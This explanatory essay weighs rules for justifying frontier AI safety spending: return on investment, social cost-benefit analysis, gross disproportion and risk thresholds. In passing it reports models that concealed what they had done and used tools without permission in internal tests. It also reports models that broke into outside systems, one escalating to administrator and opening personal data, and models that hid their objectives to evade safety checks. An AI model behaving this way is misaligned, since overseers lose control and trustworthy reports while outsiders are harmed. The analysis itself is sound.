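# Cost-benefit or gross disproportion: how frontier AI safety measures should be justified

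## The decision and the rules proposed for it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. The abilities that make these models worth paying for can also do harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or a criminal break in. Developers therefore take safety measures, meaning anything they do to lower the risk from a model, from testing it to keeping it off the market.

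No developer can afford every available safety measure, and the most drastic ones would leave it with nothing to sell. Developers and the governments that regulate them need a way to decide which measures are worth their cost and when to stop adding more. Other hazardous industries have faced the same question for decades. Their rules differ on whose losses count, how far cost can excuse inaction, and whether cost matters at all once a risk is high enough.

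### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, observers expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, especially in working without human help. But in internal tests, the new model followed its operators' instructions too loosely, concealed what it had and had not done, and used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking permission.

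Press accounts differ on how final the decision was. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay. Gangwar called it a cancellation but thought a later launch possible. A cancellation would cost more, because OpenAI would forfeit all of the extra income rather than some months of it. The cost should not include what OpenAI had already spent on training the model, because the company could not recover that money whether it released the model or withheld it.

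OpenAI was not well placed to give up sales. Citing investors, 刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, and that shareholders were disappointed that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic. At that level of revenue, a decision that reduced sales by 1% would cost OpenAI about $22 million a month. The true figure for GPT-6.1 Astra could be well above or below that.

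Neither Beaumont nor Gangwar estimates the other side of the comparison, which is any harm the model would have done in customers' hands. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in two ways that do not quite match. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a fixed standard. But Beaumont also reports that OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence in finishing tasks against its unauthorized behavior, which implies that enough usefulness could have made up for some risk.

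### What developers can buy, and what they pay

Withholding a model is the most expensive of the many safety measures open to an AI company. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies. All twelve promised safeguards on released models, and eleven promised to protect their models against theft. Nine set out conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

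Testing usually comes first. Developers try to find out the most a model can do before they release it, and often test during training and after release as well. The tests use computing power, but much of the expense is paying people. For example, Anthropic has run trials comparing novices with and without access to a model to learn whether it helps them toward a biological weapon. Testing also takes time, and a finished model earns nothing until it is released.

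The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several kinds of safeguards against misuse in a report on its members' practices. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, run automated filters on inputs and outputs, or check who the users are and give only some of them the riskiest abilities. These safeguards often make the model less useful. Data about pathogens helps a model with vaccine research as well as with weapons, and the Forum warns that removing all such material would severely degrade the model for legitimate science. Separate models that each know only one field would avoid some of this loss, but the developer would have to build and maintain all of them. Limits on access reduce sales more directly. Anthropic accepted some lost sales in June 2026, when it released a safer version of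 Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattack and defense. One of its executives called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Security keeps thieves away from a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy, and keeps the model itself from reaching systems it should not touch. OpenAI had to rebuild much of its security in the summer of 2026, after its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company cut riskier research work off from the internet, removed vulnerable shared services and moved its workloads one by one into stricter isolation. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

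OpenAI did give a figure for monitoring, which it estimates takes compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference is the running of a model, as opposed to its training). If the monitored work occupies 10,000 chips, the monitors need about 2,000 more. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. The estimate covers only the work that OpenAI monitors, and the share varies a good deal between workloads. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* misreads the figure as a 20% rise in computing overhead during development. An OpenAI spokesperson said that customers would not pay for the monitoring directly.

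Monitoring has a cost, though, because chips are scarce. In September 2026 OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. While a chip runs a monitor, it cannot serve a customer or train the next model. The cost of monitoring should be counted as the value of that lost use, which in a shortage may exceed the price of the chip and its electricity.

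Delay puts a company at a disadvantage when its competitors keep working. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI moved resources toward safety at the same time. In September it paused training of its most advanced models again. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), relays OpenAI's statement that the September pause carried a real competitive cost. It also reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks without being forced to by an accident. Both companies cited their pauses as evidence that they take safety seriously, so they had a reason to stress the sacrifice.

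### Putting a value on less risk

To compare such costs with their benefits, analysts start from expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If an incident that would cost $500 million has a 2% chance of happening this year, the expected loss is 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million. The actual loss this year will be either nothing or $500 million, and $10 million is the average over many such years.

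A safety measure rarely removes a risk completely, so its value depends on the marginal risk reduction, which is how much it lowers the probability of harm once the other measures are in place. Suppose a first filter cuts the 2% chance to 1%. This reduces the expected loss by 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million. A second filter of equal quality may catch mostly the same attacks and cut the chance only from 1% to 0.75%, which reduces the expected loss by $1.25 million. The second filter therefore might not be worth buying even at a price that easily justified the first.

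When the harm includes deaths, economists commonly use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million for a change that prevents one death on average, so the VSL is $10 million. The VSL is not a price at which anyone would agree to die, or a judgment of what a particular person's life is worth.

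Discounting counts a future loss for less than an equal loss today, because money held now can earn a return. At 3% a year, a loss of $100 million ten years from now has a present value of $100 million ÷ 1.03¹⁰, or about $74 million. At 7% it is about $51 million. The choice of rate can therefore decide whether a measure passes, particularly when the developer pays this year and the benefit arrives much later.

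### The four rules

Let *C* be the cost of a safety measure and Δ*p* the amount by which the measure reduces the probability of harm. *L* is the loss to society if the harm happens, and *F* is the part of that loss that the firm bears, for instance through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. The disproportion factor *k* is a number greater than 1, and *p* is the probability of harm that remains at a given moment.

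| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Return on investment (ROI) | Act if Δ*p* · *F* > *C* |
| Social cost-benefit analysis (CBA) | Act if Δ*p* · *L* > *C* |
| Gross disproportion | Act unless *C* > *k* · Δ*p* · *L* |
| Risk threshold | Do not proceed while *p* exceeds a set limit |

Return on investment is the gain to the spender minus the cost, divided by the cost. For a safety measure whose only gain is avoided loss, the return is (Δ*p* · *F* − *C*) ÷ *C*, which is positive exactly when Δ*p* · *F* is greater than *C*. A company that follows this rule treats safety spending like any other investment, and counts harm to strangers only to the extent that it costs the company money.

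Social cost-benefit analysis replaces *F* with *L*, so that everyone's losses count. It also widens *C* to cover costs to society. If a developer withholds a model, *C* includes the medical research or software repairs that people would have done with it, as well as the developer's lost sales.

Gross disproportion comes from British safety law, where the Court of Appeal set out the test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. It uses the same quantities as social cost-benefit analysis but favors safety by multiplying the expected loss prevented by a factor *k*. If a measure prevents $2.5 million of expected loss and *k* is 3, the developer must adopt it at any cost up to $7.5 million. If *k* is 1, the two rules differ only when cost and benefit are exactly equal.

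A risk threshold does not include *C*. While the risk is above the limit, the activity may not go ahead, however much the developer would lose by stopping. The developer may add safeguards until *p* falls below the limit, or give up the project. Below the limit, a threshold does not determine whether further measures are worth their cost, so regulators can combine it with one of the other rules.

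AI companies mostly write their thresholds in terms of what a model can do, because testing for abilities is easier than estimating a probability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching the level required stronger safeguards but did not forbid release, and OpenAI launched the model later that month.

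The inequalities also simplify by treating harm as a single event of fixed size, which safety measures can only make less likely. Some measures mainly reduce the size of the harm. For example, an alert within 30 minutes may come too late to prevent a break-in but still stop the intruder from getting far. The benefit is then *p* multiplied by the reduction in *L*, and it is compared with the cost in the same way.

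### Why AI is a hard case for all of them

These quantities are hard to estimate for frontier AI because the worst outcomes are so severe, there is little data, and the technology changes quickly.

The Frontier Model Forum's members direct their safeguards at weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that improve themselves or do AI research on their own. When potential losses are that large, even very small probabilities matter a great deal. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, an event that killed a million people would mean a loss of $10 trillion. A measure that lowered its probability by one in a million would be worth $10 million, and one that lowered it by one in a thousand would be worth $10 billion. No current test of an AI model can distinguish between those two measures.

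No one has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate *p*, as insurers have for house fires, and the effect of a safeguard, Δ*p*, is hardly better known. The Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and that methods for deleting dangerous knowledge may be reversible with modest effort. Outsiders know even less. 刘 reported that after OpenAI's August pause, skeptics online pointed out that nobody outside the company could tell whether it had paused for safety or was making an excuse for a training run that had gone badly.

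The evidence that exists goes out of date quickly. OpenAI determined on August 7, 2026, that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, confirmed it on September 1, launched the model that month and planned to release its successor in October. A developer that had measured how well a safeguard worked on one model would have had only weeks before the next model put the result in doubt. Aviation and nuclear engineers justify their systems with safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adopts them as an aspiration but concedes that the same rigor would be hard to reach for AI because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

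## The business case for safety spending

Return on investment requires less information than the other three rules. A company that follows it has to estimate only its own losses, *F*, not the larger and vaguer loss to society, *L*. It usually knows something about *F* because it has paid for lawsuits, refunds and outages before.

The people who decide how many chips and engineers go to safety also decide how many go to sales and research, and they compare the teams' requests in financial terms. A safety team can compete with the other teams on equal terms if it can show a return. Otherwise, it depends on the goodwill of whoever controls the budget that year.

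Return on investment is most useful for ranking measures against each other. In *Quantifying Information Risk and Security*, Gelbstein (2013) recommends using it to compare alternatives and warns that a return calculated for a single proposal is worth little, because anyone can find a justification for one proposal. Some errors also don't affect a ranking. For example, the order stays the same if a developer overestimates the savings from every measure by the same factor.

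Companies can also use the rule now, before a regulator defines a standard. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) proposes that before a board approves a launch, the company's finance chief should work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer obligations and pay. A company that has set money aside for a delay can afford to agree to one if its safety team asks.

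### What developers say they gain

Anthropic has argued publicly that safety helps sell its models. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" its president, Daniela Amodei, said in an interview excerpted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, that the company had found "synergies" between its safety research and building models that businesses want. For example, a training method that makes a model better at following instructions also makes it more useful for office work. Salesforce, the business software company, told Kahn that its customers in finance and health care had pushed it toward Anthropic because they thought Anthropic's model was more secure.

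Many other buyers have similar worries. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites the firm's survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026. In that survey, 55% named reliability and hallucination (confident false answers) as a top obstacle to adopting AI, and 53% named privacy and security.

Extra sales from a reputation for safety could easily outweigh everything a developer saves by avoiding incidents. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. If the company's reputation for safety brought in 1% of that, it was worth $168 million in three months, before subtracting the cost of serving those customers.

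Nobody knows whether the true share is 1%, though. Kahn concludes that Claude won business customers largely because it did their work better, especially programming. The design company Figma chose it for the quality of its code, and Microsoft for its handling of spreadsheets and slides. Isolating the return on safety would require comparing two equally capable, equally priced models that differed only in their safeguards.

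Customers also pay mainly for protection they themselves receive. A bank benefits a good deal from a model that doesn't leak the bank's confidential data, but very little from one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. The commercial argument is therefore strongest for safety measures that also make the product better for the customer.

Limiting how customers may use a model can reduce sales. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases.

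Companies file an S-1 with the US securities regulator before they first sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which the filing says must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. So it can spend on safety without a financial return. But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company also told investors that its success depends largely on building the best models, and that the models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, because the company wanted to sound as normal as possible.

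On November 19, 2026, Anthropic's first day of trading, Dario Amodei compared the company to a driver who could go 200 miles per hour but chooses 90 while learning to do it safely, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. An essay by Amodei, quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), sets out the aim of showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially. This is a weaker claim than saying that care raises profits, because a company can succeed while earning less than it might have. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that investors would put pressure on Anthropic if its safety decisions hurt profits.

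The business case for avoiding incidents is stronger. The Hugging Face break-in was expensive for OpenAI, and Anthropic has had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Mills reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, the model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. A developer that expects more such incidents can estimate what they will cost and how much it should pay to prevent them.

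### Calculating the return

Computer security specialists have made such estimates for decades. The US National Bureau of Standards recommended the basic method, annualized loss expectancy (ALE), to federal agencies in 1979. ALE is the loss from a single incident multiplied by the number of incidents expected in a year.

In his 2008 essay *Security ROI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier explains annualized loss expectancy (ALE) with the example of a shop. If a robbery would cost the shop $10,000 and the chance of one is 10% a year, the ALE is $1,000. An alarm that cuts the chance to 6% saves $400 a year, so the owner should pay no more than that per year. If two other devices would each halve the risk, either would save $500 a year. If one costs $300 and the other $700, only the first is worth buying.

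The same steps work for an AI developer. Suppose that attackers hide instructions in documents that a model reads, and trick it into leaking customers' data. (The figures here are invented.)

1. A single leak costs the developer $4 million in refunds, legal fees and lost customers.
2. The developer expects 1.5 leaks a year, so its ALE is 1.5 × $4 million, or $6 million.
3. A filter would stop 60% of the leaks. The ALE would fall to $2.4 million, a saving of $3.6 million a year.
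4. The filter costs $1.2 million a year, including the customers it annoys by blocking harmless documents.
5. The return on security investment is therefore ($3.6 million − $1.2 million) ÷ $1.2 million = 2, or 200%.

Schneier also says that a shopkeeper who spends less than the ALE is wasting money, but this is a mistake, as one of his readers pointed out. If the ALE were $1,000 and a $100 device removed the whole risk, the owner would be $900 better off and should spend no more. The ALE is the most anyone should pay for perfect protection, and the best amount to spend is normally well below it.

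### The Gordon–Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), by the accounting professors Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, models how much a company should spend on security. The company starts with an expected loss *E*. Spending on security lowers the probability of a breach, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company should keep spending until the next dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

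Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions linking spending to risk. In one, every dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. If a company's expected loss is *E* before it spends anything, spending *z* reduces that loss to *E* · e^(−*az*), where *a* measures how well the spending works. Total cost, *z* + *E* · e^(−*az*), is lowest when *z* = ln(*aE*) ÷ *a*. As a share of *E*, this spending is ln(*aE*) ÷ (*aE*), which peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when *aE* = e (about 2.718). In the other family, the cost-minimizing share is always below 1/e.

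For an expected loss of $10 million, the best spend varies as follows:

| Cut in remaining risk from each $1 million | Best spend | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | 0% |
| 10% | $0.5 million | 5% |
| 24% | $3.7 million | 37% |
| 50% | $2.8 million | 28% |
| 90% | $1.4 million | 14% |

The company spends most on security measures when they are moderately effective. It spends less when they work badly, because they are hardly worth buying, and when they work very well, because a little is enough. Even when spending is highest, the company should accept a remaining expected loss of about $3.7 million.

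A budget holder could use the 37% figure as a quick check on a request, but the figure depends on how risk falls as spending rises. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling held for every function that met their general conditions. In 2006 Jan Willemson, a computer scientist, constructed one for which the best spend was 50% of the expected loss, and showed that slightly looser conditions allowed almost 100%. Yuliy Baryshnikov, a mathematician, proved in 2012 that the ceiling holds as long as no dollar removes a larger fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

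Some protection does not meet that condition because it works only as a complete set. Suppose that a model could escape from a test environment by any of ten routes and would find any route its developer left open, so that closing only nine would achieve nothing. If closing all ten cost $9 million and removed an expected loss of $10 million, the company should spend the $9 million, which is 90% of the expected loss. A finance department that applied the 37% rule would refuse the money or, worse, approve $3.7 million, which would not reduce the expected loss at all.

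The model also assumes that a company cares only about its average loss. Gordon and Loeb set catastrophic losses aside because a company has good reason to spend more than its average loss to avoid an incident that could destroy it.

### Objections and replies

Schneier considers return on investment for security "mostly bunk in practice", and objects even to the term, because a lock only prevents losses and doesn't earn money as a new factory does. He concedes that for a company trying to meet its targets, cutting costs is the same as raising revenue. Some security products also save money when nobody attacks. A vendor commenting on TaoSecurity's *Schneier Agrees* said that a customer bought a product to stop insiders from stealing its intellectual property, and that lower operating costs repaid the price within a year. A comment on Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ripping into ROI* gives the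 simpler example of software that resets passwords automatically, which saves staff time from the first day.

Poor data are a more serious problem. Schneier complained in 2008 that security staff lacked good figures for how often attacks happened, what they cost, and how well any particular defense worked. The first two gaps have narrowed. In a 2016 paper, Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation analyzed more than 12,000 cyber incidents and found that the median data breach cost about $170,000, while the average was close to $6 million because a few were enormous. IBM's 2025 survey of 600 organizations that had suffered breaches found an average of $4.44 million. A company can start from such figures and adjust them to its size, but they are much weaker evidence of how much a particular safeguard would reduce its losses.

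Attackers also respond to defenses. Gelbstein points out that deliberate attacks are unpredictable without being random, so statistics on past attacks may not help. Unlike a storm, a burglar who meets a new lock tries the window. One way to account for this is to assume that every safeguard becomes less effective over time. In the example above, suppose attackers learn to evade the filter, so that it stops only 20% of leaks in its second year. It then saves $1.2 million, which equals its cost for the year. Over the two years it saves $4.8 million for $2.4 million, so the return falls from 200% to 100%. The filter was still worth buying, but the developer should replace it before the third year.

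Schneier's best-known objection concerns rare and expensive events. Suppose an embarrassing security failure would cost a company $20 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The company should spend at most $2,000 a year to prevent it. If the finance chief thinks the failure would cost only $10 million, the budget halves. If a vendor finds a source that puts the odds at 1 in 1,000, the budget rises tenfold. For a deadly explosion at a chlorine plant, Schneier considers losses from $100 million to $10 billion and annual odds from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. The plant could justify spending anything from $10 to $100,000 a year, depending on the guesses.

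Analysts can reply by using the whole range instead of picking one guess. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a loss and a probability at random from the ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. If every order of magnitude within Schneier's ranges is equally likely, the average result for the chlorine plant is about $4,600 a year, and three-quarters of the results fall between $100 and $10,000. A device that removed the risk for $200 a year would pay for itself in about 79% of the draws, and one that cost $50,000 a year in about 1%. The manager can buy the first and refuse the second without settling the odds, but at $3,000 a year the decision still depends on the guesses. The results are also wrong if the ranges are wrong. For example, if the true odds are 1 in 1,000, every probability the computer draws is far too low.

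Successful security is hard to see. One of Schneier's readers imagined running a city's water treatment plant and looking wasteful if nothing happened and negligent if something did. When incidents are rare, a plant's track record reveals little about whether its safeguards work. With a 1% annual chance of disaster, a plant has a 90% chance of ten quiet years. If a safeguard halves the risk, that chance rises only to 95%, so ten quiet years are almost no evidence that the safeguard works. Security teams can learn faster by counting the attacks they block and by hiring people to attack them. This shows whether a defense stops known methods, but not how often serious attackers will try.

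Vendors have an interest in the answer. Schneier advises customers to keep a vendor's method but use their own numbers. They should also check the method. O'Neill (2007), in *Calculating Security Return on Investment*, applies three definitions to the same invented organization, which spends $950,000 preparing for 100 incidents. The ratio of savings to cost is 0.97, 8.07 or 9.04, depending on which losses count as savings and which as costs. All three definitions count the damage that still occurs as a cost. Subtracting the $950,000 from the losses avoided and dividing by $950,000, as in the filter example, gives a return of about 269, or 26,900%. Most of that return is avoided damage to critical infrastructure, which O'Neill suggests the government should pay for. Without it, the return is about 32. A company can protect itself by choosing one definition in advance and applying it to every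 proposal.

Finally, a ratio favors small, cheap measures. Suppose that the developer with the $1.2 million filter could also spend $20,000 on a staff checklist that saved $200,000. The checklist has a return of 900%, compared with 200% for the filter, but its net gain is only $180,000, compared with $2.4 million for the filter. A manager whose bonus depends on the ratio would buy only the checklist. The company should therefore use the ratio only to divide a fixed budget. If the budget can grow, the company should buy every measure that saves more than it costs, after allowing for overlap with measures already in place.

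### Where frontier AI is different

These replies are good enough for many of an AI developer's losses. Data leaks, outages and embarrassing answers happen often, and the developer or its customers bear most of the cost. The developer can measure how many a filter stops, then adjust its spending a few months later. Most of the safety features that customers ask for address losses of this kind.

The data have much larger gaps for the worst incidents. Anthropic's disclosure added four break-ins to the public record, while Romanosky had data on thousands of incidents.

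Frontier AI also brings a new kind of adversary, because a developer learns how well its safeguards work partly by testing the model they are meant to restrain. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment (how closely their aims match what the developer intends) might decline as a result. A model that behaves well only during tests makes the safeguards look better than they are, and more tests of the same kind would make the developer's estimate more precise without correcting the error.

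Independent checking is harder too. Schneier's customer can replace a vendor's numbers because the two are separate companies. A frontier developer produces both the risk estimate and the sales forecast, and earns the revenue if it decides to launch. Sharma recommends that boards name who can overrule a pause and make that person record their reasons before release. This would make the estimates harder to change afterward, though it would not improve them.

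The bias toward small measures is more harmful here because the most drastic measure, withholding a model, costs so much. A company sees that cost in its next quarterly results but never sees the incident it prevented. Suppose a three-month delay cost OpenAI 1% of a quarter's revenue, or about $67 million. If the delay lowered the probability of a disaster by one percentage point, it would pay for itself only if the disaster would cost OpenAI more than $6.7 billion, a full quarter's revenue. If it lowered the probability by a tenth of a point, the loss would have to exceed $67 billion.

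A disaster could well do that much harm, but the company would count only its own share. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. A finance department that left those risks out of its calculation would be applying the rule correctly.

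## Cost-benefit analysis for society as a whole

A developer or regulator that follows social cost-benefit analysis (CBA) keeps adding safety measures until another dollar spent on them would prevent less than a dollar of harm, counting harm to the company, its customers and strangers. Beyond that point, people would be better off if someone spent the money on something else.

The main argument for the rule is that money wasted on one danger can't be used to reduce another. Suppose a government makes AI developers spend $50 million for each death they can expect to prevent, while its road engineers reject crash barriers that would save a life for every $5 million spent. Moving $50 million from AI to roads would save ten people instead of one. If every agency spends up to the same amount per life saved, moving money between them can't save more lives.

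### How regulators carry it out

Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, US agencies may adopt a rule only if its benefits justify its costs. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, reviews the agencies' cost-benefit analyses. Its instructions for these analyses, Circular A-4, apply to economically significant rules, generally those with an effect of $100 million a year or more (Graham, *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*).

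OMB issued Circular A-4 in September 2003 and replaced it in November 2023. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts. The executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the old one. OMB did so in February 2025, and agencies in 2026 work under the 2003 text.

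An invented example shows the steps. Suppose a regulator wants AI developers to verify customers who ask for advanced help with biology, because an attacker might otherwise make a pathogen that kills 10,000 people. The analysts begin with a baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. If three of five developers already verify such customers and would continue, the rule gets credit only for the other two. The analysts then compare several versions of the rule, valuing each expected death avoided at $10 million:

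| Version | Cost | Cut in probability of attack | Expected deaths avoided | Benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $20 million | 0.10 points | 10 | $100 million | $80 million |
| Medium | $60 million | 0.18 points | 18 | $180 million | $120 million |
| Strict | $150 million | 0.23 points | 23 | $230 million | $80 million |

Every version saves more than it costs, but the regulator should choose the medium one. Going from medium to strict would cost another $90 million and prevent only $50 million more harm. The light version has the best benefit-cost ratio, at 5 to 1, but ratios favor small measures here too. The US Department of Transportation's *Regulatory Impact Analysis Frequently Asked Questions* tells analysts to emphasize net benefits instead.

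The figures in the table are for costs and benefits that arrive together. If the attack would come ten years from now, the analysts must discount the benefit, and under the 2003 circular they should show results at both 3% and 7%. The strict version still has a net benefit of $21 million at 3%, but a net cost of $33 million at 7%. The medium version has the largest net benefit at both rates, though at 7% it exceeds the light version's by less than $1 million.

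The right discount rate has long been disputed. OMB's early guidance used 10%, which OMB lowered to 7% in 1992. The 2023 draft of Circular A-4 proposed 1.7%, and the final version used 2%. Cordes, an economist who reviewed the draft for OMB, says in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) that 1.7% was falsely precise and relied on years when monetary policy held interest rates down. Cordes would have preferred about 3%, with a range from 2% to 4 or 5%.

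The Center for Effective Government's *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making* objects that discounting makes rules less likely to pass a cost-benefit test if the lives they save are years away, as with rules that prevent cancer. The Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines* replies that very low rates would require people today to sacrifice too much. Our ancestors were poorer than we are, and few people would want them to have saved for us at a 1% return when better investments were available. The dispute matters less for AI harms that may come soon. For a harm two years away, raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% reduces the present value of preventing it by only about 7%.

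British officials follow the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising policies. They start from "business as usual", draw up a long list of options, and work out the social costs and benefits of a short list. They also raise cost estimates to correct for planners' optimism. Cordes gives the British discount rate as 3.5%, made up of 1.5% for preferring the present and 2% because growth is expected to make later generations richer. The Treasury has attributed one percentage point of the 1.5% to the chance that a catastrophe will wipe out a policy's benefits. A measure that made catastrophe less likely would therefore raise the value of every other long-term policy, and an ordinary appraisal would miss that gain.

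Both countries expect analysts to test how much their results depend on their assumptions. For a US rule with effects above $1 billion a year, the 2003 circular calls for probability distributions, which analysts usually produce with a Monte Carlo simulation. Analysts must also list benefits they cannot express in money, such as public trust or privacy, alongside those they can.

### Jones's estimate for AI

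*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this method to the possibility that AI kills everyone. Jones, a Stanford economist, begins with Covid-19. The disease posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response, mostly because people stayed at home and businesses closed. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large as the risk from Covid-19.

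The comparison is suggestive at best. The 0.3% is roughly the share of people who died despite the lost output, not the share whose deaths the 4% loss prevented. Jones also cautions against assuming that 4% was the right amount. Using an early mortality estimate of 0.44%, a 2020 paper by Hall, Jones and Klenow found that Americans would have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

The value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million, gives a firmer starting point. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). But the $100,000 pays for protecting all the years a person has left, so society can spread the spending over time. If the danger is 20 years away, this comes to a little over 5% of GDP a year. How much of this is worth spending depends on how much risk the money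 would remove.

Jones's model has one typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period, perhaps ten years, everyone either dies or goes on living. The person should spend until the last dollar of lost consumption hurts as much as the extra chance of survival helps. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, this gives:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

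Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is expressed in years of consumption. At about $56,000 a year, $10 million is about 180 years' worth. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

For the full model, Jones needs to know how risk falls as spending rises, and uses an exponential curve, like one of the two families that Gordon and Loeb studied:

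δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and *x* is the amount spent. Spending can remove only a fraction φ of the risk. Each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk, and α determines that fraction. Jones sets α according to the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, the initial risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The baseline also gives no weight to future generations.

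| Scenario | Recommended spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
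| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Recommended spending rises with the size of the risk, the share of it that spending can remove, and the value of life. As in the Gordon–Loeb model, it is highest when spending is moderately effective. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with input values drawn from wide ranges. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

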